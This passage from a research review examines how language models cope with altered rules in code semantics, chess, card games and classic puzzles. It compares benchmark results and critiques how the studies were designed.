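| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 78 | 2 | 38 | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 65 | 81 | 2 | 40 | 58 | 2 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 80 | 88 | 2 | 58 | 89 | 2 | 59 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
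| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

The paper's abstract gives accuracy of up to 90% under the standard rules and drops of as much as 40 to 60 points, but the table contains higher scores and larger drops. For example, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B fell from 95% to 3% when the operators were swapped in the finer notation.

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost unaffected by the swap. GPT-5-mini lost about 20 points but still got 79% of the programs right. How well o3-mini and QwQ did depended heavily on the notation. QwQ scored 71% when the swap was written in K and 7% when it was written in the finer rules, while o3-mini did better with the finer rules. As in *Code over Words*, the way the prompt states a rule can matter as much as the rule itself. These differences are far larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was usually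 below 2 points.

The standard scores are weak evidence that a model follows the supplied rules. GPT-5-mini got every program right even when the prompt contained no rules, presumably because the language works like C.

### Conflict and unfamiliarity

New symbols and swapped operators both make the model's experience with ordinary code less useful. A new symbol has no usual meaning to compete with the stated one, so if accuracy falls, the model is having trouble looking up and applying unfamiliar definitions. With a swapped +, accuracy can also fall because the model defaults to the operator's usual meaning.

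Using both the swap and the new symbols lets us compare a model's scores on two tasks that require it to consult the rules, only one of which involves a conflict with habit. If we used only the swap, models could fail because they can't apply any supplied rule they haven't practised. The new symbols alone wouldn't show what happens when a rule contradicts a habit.

Across the eleven models and two notations in the table, the median fall was 67 points with swapped operators and 21 points with new symbols. Using the K rules, Llama 3.3 ran 56% of the programs correctly when the symbols were new to it and 3% when the operators were swapped. Since it could often apply supplied definitions, an inability to use them can't explain the 3%.

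The number of altered symbols doesn't explain the difference either, because the new-symbol condition alters more of them but lowers scores less. A model has to look up what an unknown letter means, but it can read a familiar + without checking the new rule. Some models may therefore have failed because they never consulted the rule for +, and others because they consulted it and then went back to adding, but the scores don't distinguish these two failures. A reminder in the prompt might help more with the first problem than the second.

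For the four models at the top of the table, chain of thought raised accuracy by 36 to 52 points under the standard rules and by 14 to 44 points with new symbols. With swapped operators, the same models scored only 4% to 6% without chain of thought, and adding it lowered their scores in seven of eight comparisons. One likely reason is that writing out the steps makes any procedure more accurate, including the wrong one, so a model that reads + as "add" at every step will reach the default answer more reliably. Confirming this would require counting how many of the wrong answers were default errors.

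Swapped operators and new symbols had similar effects in a second PLSemanticsBench task, in which the model saw a single statement and listed, in order, the rules needed to run it. For the same eleven models using the K rules, the median fall was 13 points with swapped operators and 14 with new symbols. This task may involve less conflict with familiar meanings than the first, because a model can often find the rule for + by searching for the symbol, without working out what the rule does. Since new symbols caused a similar fall, unfamiliarity explains the results as well as reliance on familiar meanings, the explanation Thimmaiah and colleagues give.

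### Longer programs and full traces

Thimmaiah and colleagues gave the three models that did best on the short programs two harder sets. In one, a language model had translated 165 programs from C++, with a median length of 106 lines. In the other, a program generator had produced 165 random but legal programs with a median of 794 lines. These are the percentages of programs that the models got right with the K rules:

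| Model | Programs | Standard | Swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hand-adapted | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| | Translated | 94 | 85 | 91 |
| | Random | 69 | 26 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | Hand-adapted | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| | Translated | 96 | 76 | 86 |
| | Random | 51 | 14 | 23 |
| QwQ 32B | Hand-adapted | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| | Translated | 83 | 31 | 61 |
| | Random | 16 | 0 | 3 |

Gemini's gap between standard and swapped operators grew from 3 points on the short programs to 43 on the random ones. Rare lapses could produce a wide gap even if Gemini usually followed the new rules, because a single error can make a whole program count as wrong. A model that reverted to the usual meaning once in every hundred operations would get through a ten-operation program without reverting about 90% of the time, but a hundred-operation program only about 37% of the time. On the random programs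 with swapped operators, Gemini correctly predicted 53% of the variables on average, twice its score for whole programs.

The most detailed task was to write the full trace, which lists every rule in the order it applies and the value of every variable after each step. Even a program that declares two variables, sets one to 0 and enters a loop that stops immediately takes nine steps in K. Only four models correctly traced any of the hand-adapted programs, and the best score was 35%.

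Gemini scored that 35% in the finer notation, both with swapped operators and with new symbols, compared with 32% under the standard rules. In K, it scored 25% in all three conditions. So Gemini's difficulty was producing a long, exact trace, and the changed meanings did not add to it. Among the other models, the swap affected o3-mini most, lowering its score in K from 19% to 3%.

### Were the new symbols unfair?

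Language models process text in chunks called tokens. A common symbol such as + is usually one token, but a rare letter may be split into several. The Caucasian Albanian letters raised the median length of the hand-adapted programs from 81 tokens to 142, and of the random programs from about 9,200 to about 19,000. Some of the drop in performance with new symbols could therefore come from longer and more awkwardly split input.

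To test this, Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced the letters with symbols that GPT-4o-mini reads as single tokens. Its accuracy did not improve. With chain of thought, it fell from 21.8% to 19.3% in the finer notation and from 18.1% to 16.9% in K. This is good evidence about GPT-4o-mini, but they did not repeat the test on stronger models, which split text differently.

The problem doesn't affect the main comparison, because swapping operators doesn't change the token count. Extra tokens could only make the new symbols look harder than they are, and the new symbols were already the easier condition.

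In a follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) used single-token symbols throughout, such as ★ for +, and made the task much simpler. In this test, PrEx, the model only has to say whether a program will run without an error and, if not, which rule it breaks. They wanted to know whether the earlier failures came from the length of the work or from trouble with the rules themselves.

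The test uses 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and five faulty copies of each, every copy with a different fault. The faults are dividing by zero, taking a remainder with a divisor of zero, using an undeclared variable, placing a `break` outside a loop, and placing a `continue` outside a loop. The six possible answers, no fault or one of the five, are equally common, so guessing scores about 17%.

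These are some of the results on the hand-adapted programs with the K rules, in percent:

| Model | Standard | Swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 90 | 75 | 32 |
| Ministral 3 14B with chain of thought | 99 | 79 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 70 | 57 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B with chain of thought | 99 | 81 | 72 |

Scores were much higher on the simpler task, but unfamiliar symbols now seemed to lower them more than familiar operators with swapped meanings, which at face value reverses the earlier finding. Across all models and both notations, the median fall on these programs was 19 points with swapped operators and 32 with new symbols.

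The choice of faults probably explains the reversal. Marinov and colleagues rewrote each program to match the altered rules, so a division by zero such as `3045 / 0` becomes `3045 * 0` when `*` means divide. A model that reads `*` as "multiply" calls the program valid. The other four faults don't involve swapped operators, since the remainder symbol, `break` and `continue` all keep their meanings. A model that ignored the swap could still get five of the six kinds of program right, for a score of about 83%.

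The results fit this explanation well. No model scored above 81% with swapped operators on any set of programs, though several scored 99% under the standard rules. Marinov and colleagues also found that accuracy on division by zero fell when the operators were swapped. The new symbols, by contrast, replace everything, including `break` and `continue`, and the models had particular trouble recognising the two faults involving those keywords. PrEx therefore tests unfamiliarity on most of its items and conflict on only about one in six.

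Chain of thought again helped more with unfamiliar notation than with familiar notation given a new meaning. It raised Ministral 3 14B's score from 32% to 91% with new symbols, but only from 75% to 79% with swapped operators.

On the random programs, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B fell from 89% to 58% with swapped operators, a larger drop than missed divisions by zero can explain. Some of the extra errors may be false alarms, because a model that applies the symbols' usual meanings would mistake a harmless multiplication by zero for a division by zero.

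The scoring also marks some answers wrong even though they show a good grasp of the program. In one five-line example, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified a remainder after division by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. A fairer test of conflict would score the type of error separately from the rule number and include more faults that depend on a swapped operator.

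## Chess and card games under altered rules or unfamiliar positions

Games suit changed-rule tests because their rules are short and exact, and a program can check whether a move obeys them. But a new rule usually leads to positions that are rare in the training text, so a model may fail either because it doesn't apply the new rule or because the position is unfamiliar. Some chess studies keep the normal rules and change only the positions, which helps separate the two explanations.

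### Swapping the knights and bishops

In the chess test by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 with chain of thought correctly judged whether openings were legal 87.8% of the time with the normal set-up and 53.6% with the knights and bishops swapped, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without chain of thought, it scored 73.8% with the normal set-up and 50.0% with the swap. The other three models scored between 48% and 61% even with the normal set-up, so they showed little skill that the swap could reduce.

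GPT-4 understood the new set-up, answering correctly all 120 times when the comprehension check asked where the knights and bishops start. But naming a starting square is much easier than tracking the pieces through an opening.

In one sample opening, each side advances a pawn, then White moves the piece on f1 to e2 and Black moves the piece on f8 to c5. Both pieces are normally bishops, so the opening is legal. When bishops and knights swap starting squares, both pieces are knights, which can't make those moves, so the right answer to whether the opening is legal changes from "yes" to "no".

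The prompt also changes the letters that name the pieces, writing "Nfe2" (knight from the f-file to e2) in place of "Be2". On a normal board White has no knight on the f-file, so a model that ignored the swap would also correctly answer "no" here. If the other openings were written the same way, a model that always reverted to the normal board would score about 50%, not the 0% we would expect from the squares alone. We therefore can't tell from GPT-4's 53.6% whether it was guessing or reverting.

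### Changing one rule of SET

Each card in the game SET has a number, a colour, a shape and a shading, and each of these attributes has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every attribute, their values are all the same or all different.

| Card | Number | Colour | Shape | Shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | Blue | Oval | Striped |
| Second | 2 | Red | Squiggle | Striped |
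| Third | 3 | Green | Diamond | Striped |

The cards in the table form a set under the normal rules. Wu and colleagues changed only the rule for number, so that exactly two of the three cards must have the same number. The cards fail under this rule because their numbers are all different. If the third card had the number 2, the three cards would be valid under the changed rule but not the normal one.

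The model saw 12 cards containing only one set. Given two cards from that set, it had to find the third. GPT-4 scored 100% under the normal rules. Under the changed rule, it scored 61% with chain of thought and 21% without. On the comprehension check, which asked whether three given cards form a set, it scored 96% with chain of thought and 74% without. Misunderstanding the rule may therefore explain some of the 79-point gap without chain of thought, but it explains little of the 39-point gap with chain of thought.

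A default error would be easy to recognise in this game. Suppose the two given cards are 2 green open ovals and 1 green solid diamond. The missing card must show green striped squiggles under either rule. The normal rule requires 3 squiggles, and the changed rule requires 1 or 2, so a default error would get only the number wrong. The published scores don't separate these errors from others.

The changed game is also a little harder, since the model has to remember an exception instead of applying one test to all four attributes. GPT-4 did much worse under both rules when it had to find more of the set itself:

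| Cards to find | Normal rules | Changed rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 61 | 39 |
| Two | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| Three | 15 | 3 | 12 |

The gap shrinks only because the normal score is lower. The changed score drops from 61% of the normal score to 20%.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) changes the card values in a game without adding an exception to the rules. The player uses arithmetic to combine the values of four cards into 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Every test hand contains at least one of them, so the new values always matter. The test also uses larger numbers than training did, so it doesn't keep difficulty constant.

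### Normal rules, unfamiliar positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, kept the rules of chess fixed and varied how familiar the positions were. They first posted the study in January 2026 and later revised it. It uses 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- Familiar openings, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players.
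- Positions reached by ten random legal moves on each side. None of these are in the database, but they still resemble the early part of a game.
- Randomly placed pieces, with both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares. Most of these positions look nothing like a normal game.

The prompt described the whole board in a line of standard notation and asked for the best move, with a short justification. The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. The last three ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and GPT-5 also ran at a moderate setting. This table shows how often each model's move was illegal, in percent:

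| Model | Familiar openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest setting | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest setting | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

Small differences between companies' models mean little here because the GPT figures come from a different move notation than the Gemini and Claude figures. Each model gave its move in both notations. In the notation used for the Claude figures, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning also made illegal moves in at least 70% of the positions with randomly placed pieces.

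Claude's 72.0% illegal-move rate on randomly placed pieces is probably too high. Pleiss and colleagues limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 answers hit the limit because Claude started writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for only the formatted answer. Cut-off answers without a legal move counted as illegal. Excluding all cut-off answers lowers the rate to 54.3%, but the remaining positions may not be typical.

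The quality of the legal moves fell too. The chess engine Stockfish estimated how much each move worsened the player's position, in units of a pawn's value. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's legal moves worsened its position by an average of 0.26 pawns in familiar openings, 2.9 after random moves and 5.4 with randomly placed pieces. Of the GPT models, only GPT-5 with more time to reason did better than picking legal moves at random when the pieces were randomly placed.

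Weak moves are less informative than illegal ones, because some positions are harder to play well. Even Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess program that never made an illegal move, had average losses ranging from 0.04 to 0.54 pawns across the three kinds of position.

### Strange positions or a changed rule?

These results suggest that unfamiliar positions may be another cause of errors in chess variants, including GPT-4's errors with the swapped pieces. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made illegal moves 3% of the time in familiar openings and 21% of the time after random moves, although no rule had changed. The positions after random moves still had nearly all their pieces, like the openings in the swapped-piece test.

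We can't subtract one effect from the other because the studies used different models and tasks, and judging someone else's opening differs from choosing a move. But a simple experiment could separate the explanations. Swapping the knights and bishops doesn't change how any piece moves, so the model only has to remember the altered starting position. The prompts in the swapped-piece test list the moves and leave the model to work out the current board. An experimenter could instead describe that board in full, as Pleiss and colleagues did. If accuracy recovered, the model had probably failed to keep track of the altered set-up, whereas if accuracy stayed low, the strange position itself would be the better explanation.

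### Many of the errors involved check

In chess, when a player's king is under attack (in check), any move that leaves it under attack is illegal. The player to move was in check in 54% of the positions with randomly placed pieces, compared with 3.4% of those reached by random moves and 0.4% of the familiar openings. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves with randomly placed pieces came from positions where the player was in check.

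In one example, White is in check but also has a pawn close to promotion. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning moved a knight. Both moves left the king in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 got out of check legally, but its move gave up a winning position.

Pleiss and colleagues argue that a model that has learned the rules should apply them equally well in every position, because the rules don't change. That standard is fair, but their familiar openings hardly test the rule about check. A player is in check in only 2 of the 500, so a model that couldn't detect check could still play legally in almost all of them. The higher error rate with randomly placed pieces may therefore partly reflect an existing weakness in handling check that the familiar openings didn't reveal.

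Check doesn't explain the whole rise. Among positions without check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% in positions reached by random moves to 51.7% in positions with randomly placed pieces, and the other models' rates rose too. Another possible cause is that the unfamiliar board notation breaks into awkward tokens.

### What more reasoning did for GPT-5

Moderate reasoning eliminated GPT-5's illegal moves in the first two kinds of position and cut the rate in positions with randomly placed pieces from 65.0% to 12.4%. Nearly all the remaining errors involved check. GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions with check and 0.9% of those without. Its legal moves also improved, and their average loss in the random positions fell from 5.4 pawns to 1.9.

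Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. They calculate that each 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 22.5% in familiar openings but by only 3.8% when the pieces were placed randomly.

The calculation doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Reasoning reduced the total loss by 77% in familiar openings and 65% with randomly placed pieces, not a large difference. The figures per token differ so much mainly because GPT-5 used about five times as many tokens on the randomly placed pieces, an average of almost 17,000 per position. We would expect a model that works out its moves to use more tokens on harder positions. Memorisation also doesn't easily explain why illegal moves disappeared in positions reached by random moves, since none of those positions were in the database.

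The low-reasoning results are therefore weak evidence of what Gemini and Claude could do with more time, but they do show how unreliable the models' quick answers are in unusual positions.

### Models trained on chess

General-purpose models learn chess from whatever their training text contains. Researchers who train their own model can control which positions are in its training data, so they know which positions are unfamiliar to it.

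In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter model on about 525 million positions, each labelled with the best move according to Stockfish. They excluded positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens, and used them as tests.

The model made legal moves in all 2,000 familiar test positions. It also made legal moves on 97% of boards with extra pieces and in 96% of starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, for example by swapping the knights and bishops. On boards with up to 15 white knights, its moves were legal 90% of the time.

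This result looks much better than those for general-purpose models, but the tests aren't equally demanding. On the boards crowded with knights, it was White's turn and Black had only a king, so White could never be in check. Rules about the king's safety did cause errors in a set of 1,000 puzzles with unfamiliar positions, where the model made four illegal moves, all with pieces that were shielding the king from attack.

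Playing well in a variant was harder than playing legally. Mészáros and colleagues entered the model in tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish, from level 0 (the weakest) to level 4. In normal chess it finished ahead of levels 0, 1 and 2. In Chess960 it finished ahead of only level 0, although 99.4% of its moves were legal. Against players on the website Lichess, mostly a mix of people and programs, its Chess960 rating was about the same as its normal one. The researchers suggest that human opponents also rely on memorised openings and so play Chess960 less well too.

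In the Horde variant, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The model finished last in the Horde tournament, with 96% of its moves legal. It still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, perhaps because capturing pieces is useful in both Horde and standard chess. The model's input contains only the board, with no way to state a new objective. The results therefore show how well learned habits transfer, not whether the model can follow a changed rule.

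In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) shows that how often a chess model makes legal moves can depend heavily on the positions it was trained on, even when the rules stay the same. Tang trained versions of KinGPT, a small model with 25 million parameters, and tested them on puzzles in which a player can force checkmate within three moves. The version trained on other puzzles made legal moves 98.5% of the time, compared with 28.3% for the version trained on positions from full games between chess engines.

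Tang attributes the difference to the kind of positions in the training data. The amount of data may matter as much, since the puzzle version trained on 13.3 million positions and the other version on about 55,000.

The puzzle-trained KinGPT also found the best move in 81.7% of the test positions. ChessGPT, a language model about 120 times larger and trained on a wide range of chess material, found it in 27.9%. KinGPT can only pick chess moves, so a high score on one type of puzzle is weak evidence of a broad understanding of the game.

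### Recent models on other games

In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, play full games of chess against each other without a list of legal moves. The models performed about equally well early in the game but differed more in the middle. This is consistent with familiar openings hiding differences in skill, but the gap could also arise because middle-game positions require more calculation. A second competition started games from 20 popular openings, which added variety but didn't test unfamiliar positions or changed rules.

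*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) gives chess pieces new ways to move, such as exactly two squares forward. However, the models have to infer the rules from examples, so their mistakes don't show whether they would follow a rule stated in the prompt.

A closer test comes from a much simpler game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguises tic-tac-toe by stating its rules in other ways. One version just replaces X and O with B and W and leaves out the game's name. Another uses the numbers 1 to 9, and a player wins by collecting three that add up to 15. This is tic-tac-toe in disguise, because the numbers fit into a grid where every winning line has that sum:

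| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Small and mid-sized models played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. They could often adapt to the new rules, which suggests that they weren't relying only on memorised tic-tac-toe positions. One Gemini 3.1 model played a variation of the number game almost perfectly but recognised tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its written reasoning, so in most games it can't have succeeded just by openly translating the numbers back into the familiar grid.

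The disguised games are easier than swapped-piece chess in that their rules look new but don't conflict with a habit. A good move in tic-tac-toe is still good after translation. The games are closer to programs with new symbols than to programs in which + means "subtract".

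## Whether models trained to reason still fall back on defaults

Reasoning models have more opportunity to notice a changed rule and apply it step by step. Extra reasoning removed most of GPT-5's illegal chess moves, and the models that handled swapped operators best were all reasoning models. But a longer chain of thought also gives a model more chances to return to the usual answer, and some altered puzzles seem to cause this.

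### Why frequency matters in exact tasks

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed that language models do better on familiar tasks, even when a fixed procedure determines the answer, because training to predict text rewards them for knowing what text usually looks like. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected higher accuracy when the task is common, when the correct answer is likely text and, to a smaller extent, when the input is likely text.

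The effect of the answer is the least obvious of these. A model favours the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output that maximises

$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$

The first factor measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second how common the answer is as a piece of text. If only one answer fits, the second factor shouldn't matter, because the first is zero for every other answer. But a trained model only estimates the fit. Suppose it rates the correct answer as fitting ten times better than a wrong one, while the wrong one is a hundred times more common as text. The wrong answer then wins. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models calculate the two factors separately.)

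They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, several of which had a common and a rare variant. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". The prompt stated the shift and gave an example. These are some of GPT-4's scores, in percent:

| Task | Common variant | Score | Rare variant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
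| Decoding a cipher | Shift of 3 | 76 | Shift of 2 | 2 |
| Forming a word from a list of words | First letters | 76 | Second letters | 3 |
| Applying a formula | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33 | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0 |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80 | Reverse alphabetical order | 32 |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and Julius Caesar famously used a shift of 3.

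GPT-4 scored 82% on ciphers with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3 but only 2% with a shift of 2, so difficulty doesn't explain the results. It also sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), which suggests that sorting in reverse isn't harder in itself. In a large collection of web text, McCoy and colleagues found about 150 times as many mentions of alphabetical order as of reverse alphabetical order, while mentions of the two number orders differed by a factor of only 1.5. Wu and colleagues had inferred a similar effect of frequency from common and rare number bases, but they didn't count how often each base appeared.

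The counts don't perfectly predict GPT-4's accuracy. A shift of 13, which people use online to hide spoilers, was by far the most common in the collection, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. Its training text may have contained a different mix of shifts.

GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was a more likely piece of text. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences and 13% of messages made of scrambled words. In one message with unusual wording, it decoded "Copyright Users" as "Prophetic Users".

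This account doesn't require a default rule that competes with the stated one. In one example with a shift of 12, the correct answer begins with "Well". A model that used the more common shift of 13 would have written "Vdkk". GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but fits neither shift. With the rare formula, it turned 328 into 457.6, which matches neither the correct answer of 490.2 nor the 622.4 that the Celsius formula gives. GPT-4 seems to have had too little practice with the rarer shift and formula, and to have produced likely-looking text instead of the correct answer.

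An error in Pig Latin looks more like a default error. This word game moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay", but versions differ on words that begin with a vowel. When told to add "yay" to such words, GPT-4 wrote "inay" for "in", which is correct in a more common version. Single examples don't show how often each kind of error occurs, but a rare rule can evidently lower accuracy whether or not the model falls back on a default.

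### The same tests on o1

A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model did far better on the rare variants. It was 99.9% accurate at forming words from second letters, compared with 100% for first letters, and it scored about the same on both variants in all five pairs of tasks.

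When scores are this close to 100%, a remaining difference may not show, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It decoded messages shifted by 12 or 13 letters about equally well when the text was likely, but did better with 13 when the text was less likely. In the original cipher test, o1's accuracy still fell from 92% on the most likely messages to 47% on the least likely.

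OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported its length. The chain was longer when the correct answer was unlikely text. It was also far longer for the rare variants of the cipher and letter-joining tasks than for the common ones, even though o1's accuracy was nearly the same on both.

Some of the extra length may arise because the rare task is harder, since finding a word's second letter may require spelling it out. That doesn't explain the extra length for the ciphers, where shifts of 12 and 13 need the same steps. In the other three pairs, the rare variant took about as many tokens as the common one.

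### The permanently infertile rabbits

In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, a pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces a new pair every month. The number of pairs goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, where each number is the sum of the previous two. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changes the puzzle so that the first pair is permanently infertile, which means no rabbits are ever born and there is always one pair.

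A model that answered without long reasoning got the rabbit problem right. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning of the new condition but dismissed it as trivial. It concluded that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile and made the default error of going back to the Fibonacci sequence.

The full test has 164 altered questions. The AIME (an American mathematics competition) supplies 34, MATH500 (a set of hard mathematics problems) supplies 50, and the other 80 are variations on ten classic puzzles. A language model generated unusual conditions for the mathematics questions, such as removing terms from an equation before solving it. A second model and a human expert then filtered out conditions that were invalid or didn't change the solution.

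Jang and colleagues compared reasoning models with related models that reason less. The cleanest comparisons use one model with its long reasoning, or "thinking", switched off and on. This table gives the percentage of altered questions answered correctly:

| Model | AIME: off | AIME: on | MATH500: off | MATH500: on | Puzzles: off | Puzzles: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 43.4 | 29.6 | 47.1 | 30.6 | 67.7 | 37.2 |
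| Qwen3 235B | 42.7 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 23.3 | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7 | 46.7 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 73.3 | 52.8 |

Thinking lowered every score. The two Qwen3 models lost 14 to 30 points, while Gemini lost almost nothing on the puzzles.

To check whether the models had noticed the new condition, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the first 15 paragraphs of each response with the correct solution. With thinking on, 96% of Qwen3 32B's puzzle responses passed, but only 38% of those reached the correct answer, so failure to notice the condition can't explain most of its errors.

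The check is less useful for comparing quick answers with those produced after thinking, although Jang and colleagues use it for their main scores. A quick answer may fit entirely within 15 paragraphs, so it can pass because it has already reached the solution. The table counts all answers to avoid this problem.

Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in the failures:

- The model considers many readings of the question and rejects the straightforward one.
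- It decides that the question contains a typing or translation mistake. In one example, the prompt said that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.
- It follows only part of the instructions, usually the last or most noticeable part.

They also measured what share of a model's reasoning resembled the solution to the original problem more than the solution to the altered one. Accuracy changed little until this share reached about 40%, then fell sharply. In responses with wrong answers, the share grew as the reasoning went on.

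An experiment with Qwen3 32B also suggests that the later reasoning lowered accuracy on altered problems. When Jang and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning after 2,000 tokens and made it answer, its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%. The same limit lowered its score on the original AIME problems from 72.8% to 28.7%, so a short limit does not help on all problems.

Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 19.1% to 22.8% on the altered AIME problems and from 26.5% to 38.5% on the altered MATH500 problems. In the main comparison, o4-mini did worse than ChatGPT-4o on all three sets, but its scores there match its low-effort scores, so the comparison probably understates how well it would do at a higher setting.

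### Could the model reasonably suspect a mistake?

People make mistakes when they type questions, and a puzzle about infertile rabbits is an odd thing to ask, so some of the errors may come from a sensible guess that the user meant the famous version.

The wording of some prompts makes this defence weak. "Permanently infertile" is unlikely to be a typo for anything in Fibonacci's puzzle, and nobody accidentally writes that a problem is not the Tower of Hanoi. When a change left several possible answers, Jang and colleagues added instructions, such as to find the simplest valid solution. A model can also answer the question as written and add that the wording may be a mistake.

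Jang and colleagues tested the objection on the mathematics problems by adding a statement that the question had no typos and that the model must follow the instructions. They tried three versions of this hint on Qwen3 32B:

| Condition | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on, no hint | 29.6 | 30.6 |
| Hint 1 | 42.7 | 40.5 |
| Hint 2 | 37.5 | 37.0 |
| Hint 3 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
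| Thinking off, no hint | 43.4 | 47.1 |

The model kept falling back on familiar reasoning despite the hints, but the best hint recovered almost all of the drop in score that thinking had caused on the AIME problems and more than half of the drop on the MATH500 ones. Each score has a margin of error of around 6 to 8 points, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, suspicion of a mistake may explain a good part of the harm from thinking.

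The altered mathematics problems also contain real mistakes. The paper prints six samples with their answers, and three of the answers are wrong:

- One problem asks for the solutions of $\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1} = 2$. The answer lists 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero.
- Another asks for the least value of $a+b$ where $b$ can be any number greater than 1. There is no least value, because $b$ can always be closer to 1.
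- A third asks for the smallest positive value of $\frac{abc-def}{ghi}$, using each digit from 1 to 9 once, with the first six letters standing for consecutive numbers. The answer is given as 1/36, but $\frac{1 \times 5 \times 6 - 2 \times 3 \times 4}{7 \times 8 \times 9}$ equals 1/84.

Six samples are too few to show how many of the 84 mathematics problems have wrong reference answers. But such errors could penalize careful reasoning in particular, because a model that checks its work is more likely to reject −1 in the first problem and be marked wrong. The puzzles are better evidence that thinking can restore a default, because their answers are easier to verify.

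### Altered puzzles on which reasoning models did better

Two other studies of altered puzzles found higher scores for reasoning models. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) turned 97 well-known puzzles into easy questions by making small changes.

In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, though proving this takes some thought. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and every chameleon ends up maroon.

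For 64 of the altered puzzles, Malek and colleagues also made a reworded version with a new setting but the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. If a model solves the reworded version but not the altered one, the familiar wording probably misled it. The table shows the percentage correct:

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
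| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
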